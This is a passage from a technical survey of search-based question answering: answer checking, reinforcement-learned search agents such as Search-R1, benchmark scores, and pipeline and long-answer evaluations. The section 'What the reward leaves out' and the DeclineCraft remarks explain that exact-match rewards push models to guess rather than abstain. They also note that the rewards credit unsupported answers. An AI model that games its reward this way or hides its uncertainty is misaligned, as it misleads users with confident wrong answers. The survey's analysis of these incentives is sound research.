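3. The model searches for evidence on each requirement and labels it "supported", "not found" or "contradicted".
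4. The candidate's score is the number of supported requirements divided by m.
5. The system stops if the score is 1. Otherwise it tries again, up to a set number of times, and returns the candidate with the highest score.

Suppose the question is "What was the first feature film by the director of the 2005 *King Kong*?" The answer must be a feature film, Peter Jackson must have directed it, and he must not have directed an earlier one. *Braindead* meets two of these three requirements and scores 0.67, while *Bad Taste* meets all three and scores 1.

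With four attempts per question, the method raised average accuracy on four sets of difficult search questions from 59.2% to 67.4% for GPT-5-mini and from 71.3% to 76.9% for Gemini 3 Flash. Most of this gain comes from making four attempts and choosing sensibly among them. Simply asking the model to combine its four answers into one gave 66.3% and 76.8%, though at a higher cost.

The advantage of checking requirements grew with more attempts. On BrowseComp-Plus, whose questions combine many conditions, GPT-5-mini's score rose from 49.5% with one attempt to 70.0% with sixteen. It already outperformed the larger GPT-5 with twelve. Majority voting hardly improved with more attempts, because the correct answer may appear in only one or two of them.

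The BrowseComp-Plus results may slightly favor the method. Zhao and colleagues used the method's labels to look for errors in their sample of 200 questions, confirmed ten errors by hand and corrected them before scoring. Any errors the method did not flag remained in the data.

### The risk of finding only agreeing evidence

Searching with a candidate answer tends to return documents that mention it, and these often partly support it. Zhao and colleagues examined the labels for five wrong candidates from each model. GPT-5-mini had marked 43.3% of the requirements as supported, and Gemini 3 Flash 80.7%. Human reviewers agreed with about 96% of the labels, so the wrong answers did meet most of the requirements marked as supported.

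The models rarely found evidence against wrong candidates. They labeled only 5.0% and 3.6% of these candidates' requirements "contradicted", and nearly all the other failures were "not found". A system that looks only for contradictions would therefore accept many wrong answers. When Zhao and colleagues counted "not found" as support, GPT-5-mini's accuracy on BrowseComp-Plus fell from 60.5% to 50.5%, about the same as with a single attempt.

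Requiring positive evidence for every requirement helps, but the same model proposes the candidates, writes the requirements and judges the evidence, so one misreading can affect all three steps. If the model interprets *King Kong* as the 2005 film, the requirements will specify that film, and *Bad Taste* will pass every check even if the user meant the 1933 film.

Stopping at the first perfect score makes this problem worse when a question has several correct answers. Zhao and colleagues had to let the system continue after its first success to discover that some BrowseComp-Plus questions had more than one fully supported answer. A system should likewise check a candidate for each reading of an underspecified question before it stops.

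## Models trained to plan their own searches

The methods described so far follow procedures that people wrote in advance, with rules for when to split a question, guess or check. A search agent leaves these choices to the language model. Tang and colleagues call a system an agent if the model chooses during the run whether to search, what to search for and how often, and a pipeline if its designer fixed the procedure, even if that procedure contains loops.

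A search session usually goes like this:

1. The model reads the question and writes down some reasoning.
2. If it needs information, it writes a query between two special markers.
3. The software runs the query and adds the results to the prompt.
4. The model reads the results and writes either another query or its final answer.

For the question about the 2005 film King Kong, the model might run the same three searches as in a sequential split, but it isn't required to. If the second search failed, it could reword the query or look for a list of Jackson's films.

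Prompting alone can make a model plan its own searches, but small models do it badly. In *Search-R1*, Jin, Zeng and colleagues (2025) tested a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model on seven sets of questions. On average, it answered 30.4% exactly right with one ordinary search and 20.6% with Search-o1, a method that prompts the model to search when it needs to, without training it.

### How Search-R1 learns to search

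Jin and colleagues instead used reinforcement learning, in which a model tries things out and a score determines which behavior becomes more likely. They needed only questions with known short answers, not examples of good searches:

1. The model runs whole search sessions on a batch of questions. It picks its words partly at random, so the sessions differ.
2. A program compares each final answer with the reference. The reward is 1 for an exact match and 0 otherwise.
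3. The training algorithm changes the model's parameters so that the text it wrote in successful sessions becomes more probable and the text from failed sessions becomes less probable.
4. The changed model runs new sessions, and the cycle repeats.

Suppose the model runs five sessions on one question and two end with the right answer. The average reward is 0.4, so the two successful sessions are 0.6 above average and the other three are 0.4 below. In its simplest form, the algorithm GRPO uses these differences to set how strongly each session is encouraged or discouraged. Jin and colleagues mostly used an older algorithm, PPO, in which a second network estimates the expected reward. Both algorithms also limit how far the model can drift from its starting point.

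A session includes retrieved passages that the model did not write. Jin and colleagues left these out of the training calculation so that training changed only how the model reasons, searches and answers. When they included the passages, average accuracy fell from 43.1% to 34.3%.

The table shows the share of exactly correct answers for the 7-billion-parameter model, searching Wikipedia with three passages per search.

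| Method | HotpotQA | MuSiQue | Average of seven sets |
|---|---|---|---|
| No search | 18.3% | 3.1% | 18.1% |
| One search | 29.9% | 5.8% | 30.4% |
| IRCoT | 13.3% | 7.2% | 23.9% |
| Trained the same way, but without search | 24.2% | 8.3% | 27.6% |
| Search-R1 | 43.3% | 19.6% | 43.1% |

Some of the improvement over a single search probably has little to do with planning. Accuracy rose by 13 points even on Natural Questions, where one search is usually enough. Training used questions from Natural Questions and HotpotQA, so the model could also learn how their reference answers are worded, which helps when only exact matches count as correct. The five datasets not used in training are more informative. On these, accuracy rose by about 6 points on single-step questions and 17 on multi-step ones, as we would expect if the model had learned to search in steps.

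The model also searched more often as training went on, though it was not directly rewarded for doing so. A 3-billion-parameter model gained less, reaching at most 33.6%, compared with 27.0% with one search.

### What the reward leaves out

The reward depends only on the final answer. For the question "In what year did the first film by the director of the 2005 *King Kong* come out?", a model gets a reward of 1 if it searches for the director, finds *Bad Taste* and answers "1987". It also gets 1 if it answers "1987" from memory without reading anything, or if it names the wrong film but happens to give the right year. It gets 0 if it finds all the evidence but answers "December 1987".

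Training therefore gives no direct reward for supporting the intermediate claims, and encourages it only to the extent that well-supported steps lead to correct answers more often.

The reward also gives the model no reason to abstain. A guess with probability p of being right receives an average reward of p, while "I don't know" receives 0, so guessing is better however small p is. An answer that covers all three *King Kong*s would also receive 0 if the reference names only one director's film.

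This scheme doesn't work for long answers, because a model's account of the reception of *Bad Taste*, for example, would not match a reference sentence word for word. A language model could judge the answer instead, but Jin and colleagues avoided learned judges because they add computation and complexity, and because large-scale training is sensitive to the form of the reward.

### Several versions of each query

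Search-R1 sends one query at a time, so it can still miss the relevant passage because of how the query is worded. In October 2025, Zhao, Yu and Xu introduced ExpandSearch in *Beyond the limitation of a single query*. It trains the model to write several versions of each query and search with all of them at once. A second language model, which stays unchanged during training, summarizes the results before the first model reads them. The first model is again rewarded for an exact match, with a small bonus for following the required format.

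To compare the systems fairly, Zhao and colleagues gave each 15 passages per round. ExpandSearch retrieved five passages for each of three queries, while Search-R1 retrieved all 15 with one query. The scores are averages over the same seven test sets.

| System | Exactly right |
|---|---|
| Search-R1 | 33.2% |
| Search-R1 with several queries and summaries, but no training in using them | 33.0% |
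| ExpandSearch without summaries | 36.4% |
| ExpandSearch | 44.6% |

Zhao and colleagues conclude that extra queries can do harm without training. The average across all seven datasets barely shows this because of a large gain on Bamboogle. On the other six, the average fell by almost 2 points.

Without the summaries, ExpandSearch's lead over Search-R1 fell from 11.4 points to 3.2. Average accuracy also rose with a larger summarizer, from 38.9% with an 8-billion-parameter Llama model to 43.3% with a 70-billion-parameter one. Because the agent's success depends partly on a stronger model reading the passages for it, comparing it with other agents by size alone is misleading.

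Using two versions of the query instead of one improved accuracy by 6.7% on average, and adding a third improved it by less. Each version retrieves its own passages, so part of the gain may come from having more text.

A language model classified 63% of the trained agent's queries as rewordings and 37% as changes of meaning. "His death place" is a rewording of "where did he die", while searching for "Alex's family" instead of "Alex's father" changes the meaning. Zhao and colleagues infer from these shares that wording is the bigger problem for dense retrieval. Their accuracy results don't clearly support this, because removing the rewordings lowered accuracy to 40.7%, while removing the changes of meaning lowered it slightly more, to 40.1%.

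### Training a model only to search

Search-R1 learns both searching and answering from a single score. Chroma (2026), a company that makes search databases, separated the two tasks in March 2026. Its 20-billion-parameter model, Context-1, searches and returns a ranked list of documents, and another model writes the answer. *BIT.UA at BioASQ 14B* describes a team that connected Context-1 to a collection of biomedical papers and passed the results to their own rerankers.

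Context-1 can search by keyword and meaning together, look for an exact pattern of characters, read a whole document, and discard passages it no longer needs. Discarding them helps because every search fills more of the prompt's limited space. The software also excludes passages the model has already seen, so repeated searches return only new ones.

Chroma first trained the model on search sessions recorded from larger models, then used reinforcement learning, with eight sessions for each of 128 questions at every step. It discarded any group of eight sessions that all earned the same reward, because equal rewards don't indicate which behavior was better. It also started with easier questions, because an untrained model may fail every time on hard ones.

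The reward has several parts:

- The largest part scores the returned documents, counting recall 16 times as much as precision at first and 4 times as much later. The answering model can ignore an irrelevant document but can't recover a missing one.
- The model gets credit for every needed document it encounters, even if it later discards it. Without this, it could learn to run one or two broad searches and stop.
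- It gets a bonus for returning a passage that contains the answer.
- It loses points for very long sessions and for discarding passages one at a time.

This partly fills the gap in Search-R1's reward by also rewarding the model for finding the evidence for an intermediate step. Scoring this requires knowing which documents each question needs, so Chroma had language models generate more than 8,000 questions along with their supporting documents.

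| | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Needed documents encountered during the search | 64.0% | 73.9% |
| Needed documents returned at the end | 36.1% | 64.1% |
| Questions for which it returned the answer | 54.1% | 79.8% |

Most of the improvement came from better selection. Before training, the model returned only a little over half of the needed documents it had encountered. Afterward it returned about 87%. A search agent can therefore find the right passage and still fail by discarding it, which can't happen with a single search.

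### Changing the goal during a search

*STEERSEARCH* (Thakur, Liao and colleagues, October 2026) studied interruptions in which a user corrects a research agent, as opposed to the agent noticing its own mistake. For example, a user watching an agent research *Bad Taste* might interrupt to say that they meant the 1933 film.

One study found that agents trained on fixed questions often search for what the user now wants but then answer the earlier question. In one example, the agent has found that Louis Dunbar played for the Harlem Globetrotters, and the user then asks how many countries that team has played in. The agent has to keep the team's name but stop treating it as the answer.

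Thakur and colleagues measured the problem by turning multi-step questions into series of interruptions. A 3-billion-parameter model trained like Search-R1 answered 33.9% of the original questions on average, but only 11.1% of the interrupted versions. A newer 4-billion-parameter model's score fell much less, from 41.5% to 36.6%.

SteerSearch interrupts training sessions at random points to split the question into steps, give a hint, or clarify an ambiguity. If the model answers before the last interruption, the software deletes that answer but keeps the evidence. This training raised accuracy on interrupted questions from 11.1% to 31.3% for the smaller model and from 36.6% to 44.6% for the newer one, without making either worse at ordinary questions. Adding a reward for reasoning that moved toward the new goal raised the scores to 39.6% and 45.1%.

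Commercial models have also had the opposite problem. OpenAI writes in *GPT-6 Astra*, its announcement of a model released in September 2026, that earlier models sometimes treated a user's new message as a whole new goal and lost track of the original request. It reports that the new model does this less, but gives no measurements.

### Scores on hard search tests

The best-known test of search agents is BrowseComp, a set of 1,266 hard questions with short answers that a model must find on the web. For one question, the model must find the birthplace of an author who is identified only through a literary prize, the winner of that prize and the city where both writers spent time. BrowseComp-Plus pairs 830 of these questions with a fixed collection of 100,195 documents, so every system searches the same material.

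Steel.dev, a website that collects published scores, listed these results for BrowseComp in October 2026:

| System | Score | Reported |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5, several agents | 93.3% | June 2026 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, four agents | 92.2% | July 2026 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 91.5% | September 2026 |
| Kimi K3, open weights | 91.2% | July 2026 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 90.8% | July 2026 |
| Claude Mythos 5, one agent | 88.0% | June 2026 |
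| AREX-2, open weights, 27 billion parameters | 84.0% | September 2026 |

Running several agents in parallel cut Mythos 5's error rate from 12.0% to 6.7%. These systems can do far more searching than the three-step chain in the King Kong example required. AREX-2 could take up to 1,500 turns per question, and Opus 5 could use up to 10 million tokens.

*Jais 3* (2026) warns that each model runs in different software, so small differences between the scores mean little. For example, Qwen3.5-397B scored 78.6% when the software cleared a full prompt by discarding all old search results, and 69.0% when it used a simpler method of condensing them. But the high scores don't come only from generous setups. In an outside test by OpenRouter in August 2026, Opus 5 scored 89.0% with a limit of 25 turns (95% confidence interval 86.2% to 91.3%).

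Training a small model to search doesn't bring it to this level. In *CAFE* (2026), training raised a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model's score on BrowseComp-Plus only from 4.4% to 7.7%. Newer models of moderate size do far better. The 27-billion-parameter agent in *Bathys* (2026) scored within three points of DeepSeek-V4-Pro's 83.4% on BrowseComp. Size alone doesn't explain the difference, since the much larger Sarvam-105B scored 49.5%, according to *Benchmark-Based Comparative Assessment of Publicly Benchmarked Indian Foundation Models* (2026).

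### How much of the original failure remains

When a question is clear and has one short answer, repeated search largely solves the problem of the missing bridge entity, at least for strong models with a large budget. These models still miss roughly one in ten BrowseComp questions. On BrowseComp-Plus, models do well when given all the needed documents, which Chroma takes as a sign that most remaining errors come from the search.

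Questions with misleading sources are harder. Chroma also tested systems on Seal-0, 111 questions chosen because several models had repeatedly failed on them, and scored each system on whether it found the supporting web pages. Context-1 scored 0.32 in one run, and the best large model scored 0.72. The list of correct pages is incomplete, so some searches counted as misses did find supporting pages.

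BrowseComp questions have one intended answer, so they don't test how well an agent handles ambiguity. In the DEEPAMBIGQA test, GPT-5 could search Wikipedia without limit but gave the complete set of right answers for only 13% of ambiguous questions. More searches don't help if none of them covers the 1933 film. Chroma says its training did not cover ambiguous or underspecified requests. OpenAI writes that GPT-6 Astra asks a question when the answer could change the outcome, but BrowseComp doesn't measure this.

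In *DeclineCraft*, allowing more rounds of search also made models abstain less often on questions the collection could not answer. Rewarding correct final answers tends to reduce abstention too. As a next step, Chroma suggests testing abstention with questions for which the agent should recognize that no satisfying answer exists.

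## Whether the gains survive in a complete pipeline

Most of the tests so far added one method to a simple pipeline and measured the difference. A working system usually combines several methods, and two of them may fix the same mistakes. For example, if a reranker already moves the reviews of *Bad Taste* to the top, searching with a guessed answer to get them there adds nothing.

In *Retrieval Augmented Generation Compositionality*, Levy, Shlomov and Choshen built a testing framework called LASAGNA to measure how such methods work together.

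### Varying eight stages together

The eight stages were the embedding model, the method of splitting documents into passages, text added to passages before indexing, the retriever, query augmentation, reranking, compression of the retrieved text, and a check on the passages or the answer. Query augmentation covers anything a system does to the question before searching, such as HyDE (searching with guessed answers) or decomposition (splitting the question). With two to five options per stage, there are 30,720 possible pipelines.

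Levy and colleagues used an algorithm to choose 242 pipelines that would best separate the effects of individual stages and pairs of stages. They ran 167 of these, dropped 63 because an early test found no benefit from a graph-based index, and had 12 fail. They tested narrower changes with another 138 pipelines and ran four complete pipelines on collections of 5,000 to 200,000 documents.

The main design used only 149 questions, 93 to measure retrieval and 56 to measure the faithfulness of answers. It measured faithfulness for 122 of the pipelines. GPT-5.1 both wrote the answers and judged them, splitting each answer into claims and calculating the share that the retrieved passages supported.

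To compare the stages, the researchers used eta squared (η²), the share of the variation in scores that is associated with the choice made at one stage. Suppose two pipelines without a reranker score 0.40 and 0.44, and two with one score 0.48 and 0.52. The squared distances of these scores from the overall average of 0.46 add up to 0.0080. If every pipeline scored its group's average, 0.42 or 0.50, the sum would be 0.0064. Then η² = 0.0064/0.0080 = 0.8, so whether a pipeline reranks accounts for 80% of the variation.

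For NDCG@10, the embedding model had the highest η² (0.164), followed by the text added to passages (0.144) and reranking (0.090). For faithfulness, query augmentation (0.224) and the check (0.217) had the highest values, while the embedding model and the added text were each below 0.02. These shares of variance overlap, so they can't be added up. They also don't show direction, so a stage can have a high η² because some of its options lower the score.

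### How much of the predicted gain remains

Levy and colleagues tested changes to a retrieval pipeline one at a time, starting from an NDCG@10 of 0.412. The three that helped most were reranking (+0.084), putting the first 100 tokens of a document in front of its passages (+0.062), and turning off a step that favors varied results (+0.046). If these gains added up, the score would rise by 0.192, or 47%. A pipeline with all three changes reached only 0.483, a gain of 17%. Across 17 combinations, between 7% and 72% of the predicted gain disappeared, with a median of 41%.

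The 47% prediction is somewhat too high because the combined pipeline used a different reranker from the one that had added 0.084. In a separate comparison, that earlier reranker raised NDCG@10 by 0.043, while the pipeline's reranker raised it by 0.017. Subtracting the difference lowers the prediction to about 40%, which is still more than twice the actual gain.

The likely explanation is that the methods partly do the same job. For HyDE and reranking, the researchers estimated the overlap as

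(both − reranking only) − (HyDE only − neither)

HyDE seemed to add less with a reranker than without one. The difference was −0.066, but the 95% confidence interval (−0.135 to 0.003) just includes zero, so HyDE may add as much in both cases.

Removing HyDE lowered NDCG@10 by 0.031 in one of the complete pipelines and raised it by 0.008 in another. The reason for the difference remains unclear. Levy and colleagues suggest that HyDE needs a reranker to filter out passages found through bad guesses, but both pipelines had one.

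Gains in faithfulness seemed to add up better. The expected gain from combining four separate improvements was 28%, and the best complete pipeline gained 32%. But that pipeline was not a combination of those four improvements, and choosing the best of more than 100 pipelines tends to select one whose score was raised by luck.

One can also search for a good combination directly instead of predicting it. *RAGSmith* (Kartal, Kose and colleagues, 2025) did this for six subjects, with 100 questions on each. For each subject, a genetic algorithm tried about 100 of the 46,080 possible pipelines, repeatedly recombining the best ones. The best pipelines found beat a basic pipeline by an average of 3.8% on a score that combined retrieval and answer quality. All of them had the model review and revise its answer, but query expansion was worth including only for some subjects.

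The best combination can also change as the collection grows. Two complete pipelines in the LASAGNA study, Standard and Balanced, used HyDE and a reranker. Standard wrote its answer directly, while Balanced added further rounds of search, checks and compression. With 5,000 documents, Standard retrieved slightly better (0.510 against 0.504). With 200,000, Balanced retrieved better (0.491 against 0.432). A company that tests pipelines on a small sample of its files may therefore choose one that does worse on the full collection.

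### Guesses and sub-questions side by side

Levy and colleagues also added each method to the same baseline separately:

| Added method | Change in NDCG@10 | Change in faithfulness | Added time |
|---|---|---|---|
| HyDE | +0.026 | +0.01 | 0.32 s |
| Three versions of the query, with merged results | +0.007 | 0.00 | 2.6 s |
| Decomposition | +0.002 | 0.00 | 2.4 s |
| Query expansion | −0.014 | −0.01 | 2.6 s |
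| Reranking | +0.084 | +0.02 | 0.18 s |
| Up to three rounds of search, directed by the model | −0.015 | +0.05 | 8.2 s |

HyDE did best among the four methods that change the query, but reranking helped retrieval three times as much and took less time.

The order of the four methods is unreliable. In another round of tests, searching with three versions of the query raised NDCG@10 from 0.418 to 0.467, and query expansion raised it to 0.445 instead of lowering it. Estimates of HyDE's gain ranged from 3.1%, the figure the researchers highlight, to 11%. Each test had fewer than 100 questions, so results on a few questions could change the order.

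The study is also a weak test of decomposition. Only 22 of the 93 retrieval questions came from HotpotQA, the only multi-step dataset among them. In the second round, the score was 0.4184 both with and without decomposition, which may mean that the sub-questions never affected the search results.

One guess worked better than several in the most careful HyDE test, which the researchers ran after fixing a contamination problem. It raised NDCG@10 from 0.460 to 0.512, while three guesses raised it to 0.493 and five to 0.495. The researchers suspect that averaging the guesses adds noise, although Gao and colleagues introduced averaging partly to weaken invented details.

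Other comparisons rank the methods differently. In Zhang's test, HyDE made retrieval worse on average, while Query2doc improved it. In Li and colleagues' test on science questions, sub-questions and a single guess each helped only slightly, and by about the same amount. None of these results supports choosing one method for every system.

### Sub-questions and later checks

Query augmentation had the highest η² for faithfulness at least partly because decomposition lowered faithfulness scores. Average faithfulness was 0.645 with decomposition, 0.778 with no augmentation, and 0.781 with step-back prompting, which first asks a more general question. Levy and colleagues suspect that sub-questions bring in less relevant passages.

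A later check might remove such passages or the claims based on them. The study included three such checks: CRAG, which grades the retrieved passages and can search again; Self-RAG, which has the model criticize its own draft; and Speculative-RAG, which writes several drafts and verifies them. Speculative-RAG had the highest average faithfulness (0.811), followed by Self-RAG (0.760). CRAG (0.692) scored about the same as having no check (0.691).

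To see whether decomposition works better with some checks than others, the researchers tested 20 combinations of augmentation and check. They compared each score with the one expected if the two effects simply added up:

| Check used with decomposition | Faithfulness compared with expectation |
|---|---|
| None | 5.0 points lower |
| Self-RAG | 3.6 points lower |
| CRAG | 3.9 points higher |
| Speculative-RAG | 4.7 points higher |

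The paper concludes that decomposition helps only when combined with an active check. The table is weaker evidence for this than it looks. The expected score already includes decomposition's low average, so the four differences must add up to zero, and some would be positive even if decomposition made every pipeline less faithful. In a separate test, two language models compared answers from 12 of the combinations in pairs, and decomposition with CRAG came last.

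The effect was also small. Interactions between augmentation and checks accounted for 3.3% of the variation in faithfulness that the two stages' separate effects left unexplained. Before the study, Levy and colleagues had predicted that interactions between all pairs of stages would together account for at least 20%, but their main test did not confirm this. The test of 20 combinations used only 43 questions instead of the planned 200.

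Checking the retrieved passages can also do harm. In one multi-step example, the check discarded 14 of the 15 passages, leaving the model with very little evidence.

### Better retrieval without more faithful answers

Across the 113 pipelines scored on both retrieval quality (NDCG@10) and faithfulness, the correlation between the two was −0.01, which means they had almost no linear relationship. Levy and colleagues conclude that designers have to measure both.

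The correlation does not rule out an effect of retrieval on faithfulness. Each pipeline's NDCG@10 was measured on medical and financial searches, but its faithfulness was measured on Wikipedia questions. The correlation also compares averages for whole pipelines. Within one pipeline, questions with better passages might still get more faithful answers.

The four complete pipelines give a better comparison because their scores come from the same Wikipedia test sets. The first faithfulness column uses each pipeline's own instructions for writing the answer. For the second, GPT-5.1 wrote new answers from the passages each pipeline had retrieved, using the same instructions for all four.

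| Pipeline | NDCG@10 | Faithfulness, own instructions | Faithfulness, same instructions | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Speed | 0.541 | 0.524 | 0.565 | 0.7 s |
| Standard | 0.860 | 0.739 | 0.758 | 5.3 s |
| Balanced | 0.840 | 0.911 | 0.765 | 12.3 s |
| Max-Reliable | 0.804 | 0.916 | 0.687 | 14.2 s |

Speed, which has a small embedding model and no reranker, was worst on all three quality measures, so very poor retrieval seems to hurt faithfulness. Among the other three, the large differences in the first faithfulness column shrink or reverse in the second. The instructions in Balanced and Max-Reliable were to cite a passage for each claim and to admit when the evidence was insufficient, while the instruction in Standard was to write one short sentence. Much of the apparent advantage of Balanced and Max-Reliable may therefore come from their instructions.

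The model that writes the answer also affects faithfulness. When Claude Sonnet 4.5 replaced GPT-5.1, with the same passages and instructions, Speed's faithfulness rose from 0.565 to 0.749, but Balanced's rose only from 0.765 to 0.792. A better generator can make up for some of the faithfulness lost by using a simpler pipeline.

Faithfulness can rise even while answers get worse. When the collection grew from 5,000 to 200,000 documents, Standard's NDCG@10 on these questions fell from 0.860 to 0.789, and the number of its answers that exactly matched the reference fell from seven of 43 to four. Its faithfulness rose from 0.739 to 0.793. These counts of correct answers are small, and a correct answer in a full sentence may fail to match a short reference. Still, we would expect this pattern if the model faithfully reported passages that did not answer the question.

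One of the study's examples shows how a guess can cause this. The question is about the borough where the 1918 silent film *The Soul of Buddha* was shot. One HyDE guess correctly named Fort Lee, New Jersey, and led to the needed passage. Another named Brooklyn, and without a reranker, a passage about Brooklyn ranked above the needed one. An answer that accurately repeated the Brooklyn passage would get a perfect faithfulness score despite describing the wrong place.

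Whether better retrieval reduces hallucinations therefore depends on what counts as a hallucination. Suppose 80% of a model's claims are faithful, and 60% of the others are true. If better passages raise the share of faithful claims that are true from 70% to 95%, the share of all claims that are true rises from 68% to 88%, but faithfulness stays at 80%. A study that measures only unsupported claims, as LASAGNA does, would show no improvement, so LASAGNA's correlation can't settle whether better retrieval makes answers more accurate.

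Uncertainty in the judge's scores also makes differences of a few points between pipelines hard to trust. On 50 answers, GPT-5.1's scores correlated at 0.83 and 0.77 with those of two human experts, who agreed with each other at 0.96. Its agreement with Claude Opus 4.7 was only moderate, at 0.44 on 220 answers. When the two models in the pairwise test compared combinations with similar scores, they called 79% of the comparisons ties.

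### Calls, searches and seconds

Searches take little time compared with calls to a language model. In the LASAGNA study, a plain dense search took about 0.18 seconds, while most methods that had a model rewrite the query added more than two seconds.

To see how this adds up, suppose that each model call takes 2 seconds and each search 0.2 seconds, and take the King Kong question without a year. These are the costs before the model starts on the final answer:

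| Method | Model calls | Searches | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Question as written | 0 | 1 | 0.2 s |
| One guessed answer, covering one film | 1 | 1 | 2.2 s |
| Three guesses, split into nine statements | 2 | 9, all at once | 4.2 s |
| A chain of three sub-questions for each film | 18 | 9, in three rounds | 12.6 s |

The chains assume that the number of films, three, is already known and that the system works on all three at once. Each round needs one call to write the sub-question and another to answer it. The nine statements take a third of the time, but only because the model guesses the names that the chains look up.

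The added time and the number of model calls vary with the setup. Levy and colleagues report that HyDE doubled the time for the first search. Elsewhere they report that it added 0.32 seconds, or two to three seconds with three guesses. Pipelines that search in several rounds made 10 to 15 model calls per question.

A heavier pipeline doesn't always give better answers. Researchers compared a pipeline that used HyDE and a large reranker with one that used neither, on collections of 100,000 and 200,000 documents. The lighter pipeline was 10 to 20 times as fast, averaging 8.3 seconds against 134.3 on the larger collection. Neither faithfulness nor overlap with reference answers differed significantly, but the comparison used only about 9 to 20 questions from each test set, so it could have missed a modest benefit.

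How much delay is acceptable depends on the user. The study combines quality and time in one score, where t is the average time and L is the longest acceptable wait:

NDCG@10 × faithfulness × (1 − t/L)

With a limit of 30 seconds, Standard scores 0.523 and Balanced 0.453. With 60 seconds, Balanced leads by 0.609 to 0.579. But these scores use faithfulness figures measured with each pipeline's own instructions. With the figures measured under identical instructions, Standard leads at any limit because it retrieves better, is faster and is almost as faithful.

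Systems can avoid some of the extra model calls when users ask similar questions. Hu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *RAG without Forgetting*, point out that systems normally discard the added text after each search and generate it again the next time. Their method saves text that led to a successful search or answer by adding its vector to the vectors of the passages it helped to find, so later searches can benefit without another model call.

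Hu and colleagues state that adding text to the passage is equivalent to adding it to the query, but this is not exact. With q for the query, e for the added text and k for the passage, the two dot products are

(q + e) · k = q · k + e · k

q · (k + e) = q · k + q · e

The extra term measures how well the added text matches the passage in the first and the query in the second, so saved text may rank passages differently from a fresh guess. The method also needs a way to tell which searches succeeded, and it saves little on a question nobody asks again.

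## What tests on long answers show about hallucination

Most tests of splitting the question and searching with candidate answers score either short answers or only the search results. In a long answer, every extra claim gives the model another chance to be wrong. Finding more evidence could make a long answer more accurate, or it could just make it longer.

### How researchers score a long answer

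Researchers first split the answer into claims. Some use a language model for this, and others simply treat every sentence as one claim. They can then check the claims in three ways:

- Claim recall is the share of the claims in a reference answer that the model's answer also contains.
- Citation recall is the share of the claims in the model's answer that the cited documents support.
- A truth check compares each claim with the web or another trusted source, whatever the answer cites.

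People can make these comparisons, but most studies use a natural language inference (NLI) model, which estimates the probability that a statement follows from a passage.

Suppose the reference answer makes four claims: Peter Jackson directed the 2005 *King Kong*, *Bad Taste* was his first feature, its reviews were mixed, and it later gained a cult following. A model's answer also makes four claims and cites an encyclopedia entry on *King Kong*, the review in *Empire*, and the fan page that wrongly lists a prize.

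| Claim in the model's answer | In the reference? | Supported by a cited document? | True? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jackson directed the 2005 *King Kong* | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| *Bad Taste* was his first feature | Yes | No | Yes |
| *Empire* gave it three stars out of five | No | Yes | Yes |
| It won a prize in 1989 | No | Yes | No |

The answer contains two of the four reference claims, so claim recall is 50%. Three of its own four claims have support, so citation recall is 75%. One of those three supported claims is false, and the unsupported claim is true.

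Claim recall does not count claims that are absent from the reference. The true claim about *Empire* and the false one about the prize therefore do not affect it, and ten more false claims would not lower it. Citation recall does not account for missing content or errors in the sources, so an answer that said only that Jackson directed the film would score 100% on it.

### Sub-questions in a chain and in parallel

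In *FaVe*, Kim, Lee and colleagues (2025) used claim recall and citation recall to test whether answering sub-questions one after another improves long answers. They took 1,000 questions from ELI5, a dataset from a Reddit forum where people ask for simple explanations. Most are "why", "how" or "what" questions that call for answers of about 120 words.

In a chained system, the prompt contains all the earlier answers, so a mistake in one can affect both the next sub-question and later answers.

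In one example, a user asks how devices determine how much battery charge remains. The system's first sub-question is how to measure battery life, and it retrieves a passage about a nanowire battery that holds ten times the usual charge. It wrongly answers that nanowires measure battery life, so its next sub-question is how nanowires work. A third sub-question, about types of battery sensors, retrieves a useful passage, but the earlier answers are still in the prompt, and the model writes about nanowires again.

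Kim and colleagues removed both links. Their model writes all the sub-questions before answering any. It then answers each one separately, using only the two best documents for that sub-question, and software joins the answers. Since no answer depends on another, the model can write them all at the same time.

The full system, FaVe, also checks the sub-questions. The model writes eight different sets of them, and a selector scores each set:

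r = (r_q + r_d) / 2

To get r_q, the selector counts the sub-questions that the model judges relevant to the original question, up to five, and divides by five. r_d is the average relevance score of the top document for each sub-question. If a set has three relevant sub-questions and an average document score of 0.7, r = (0.6 + 0.7)/2 = 0.65. FaVe answers the set with the highest r.

Kim and colleagues also trained the model that writes the sub-questions. They compared pairs of sub-question sets for the same training question and trained the model to prefer one set when its answers covered at least two more reference claims than the other's.

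The table gives the results for Vicuna, an open model with 13 billion parameters.

| Method | Claim recall | Citation recall | Time per question |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain retrieval | 10.4% | 45.4% | 8.9 s |
| Chained sub-questions | 11.3% | 45.8% | 21.9 s |
| Parallel sub-questions, unchecked | 12.8% | 52.1% | 8.1 s |
| Parallel, with trained writer only | 13.0% | 52.6% | 9.1 s |
| Parallel, with selector only | 14.0% | 54.6% | 9.1 s |
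| FaVe (both) | 15.3% | 55.8% | 9.1 s |

Chaining barely improved the answers and took more than twice as long. FaVe's gain in citation recall came mostly from breaking the two links, and its gain in claim recall mostly from checking the sub-questions. The selector helped more than the training, but using both worked best.

Restoring the links one at a time showed that each caused a different problem. When answers could influence only later sub-questions, claim recall was about the same as with plain retrieval. Letting them influence only later answers made citation recall fall with each sub-question, and it ended lower than with plain retrieval.

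Even with FaVe, the cited documents did not support 44% of the claims. FaVe's claim recall looks very low partly because ELI5 supplies only one reference answer per question. Kim and colleagues found that 60% to 80% of the claims in the models' answers were missing from that reference. They therefore asked three people to compare answers to 50 questions without a reference. These judges preferred FaVe to plain retrieval in 58.7% of comparisons and plain retrieval to FaVe in 26.0%. They preferred FaVe to chaining by 45.0% to 39.6%, a gap small enough to be due to chance.

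The models are also old. Besides Vicuna, Kim and colleagues tested a March 2023 version of GPT-3.5, where chaining raised claim recall from 12.0% to 13.4% but lowered citation recall from 51.1% to 45.6%. The smallest Vicuna model, with 7 billion parameters, did worse with chaining than with plain retrieval, but the 33-billion-parameter version had much better claim recall with chaining. Current models make fewer mistakes at each step, so chaining would probably do less harm.

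The experiment is a poor test of whether sub-questions can find hidden bridge entities, because FaVe, to save time, retrieved 100 documents with the user's original question and used the sub-questions only to rerank them. If those 100 documents are all about the giant ape, even a perfect sub-question can't find the reviews of *Bad Taste*.

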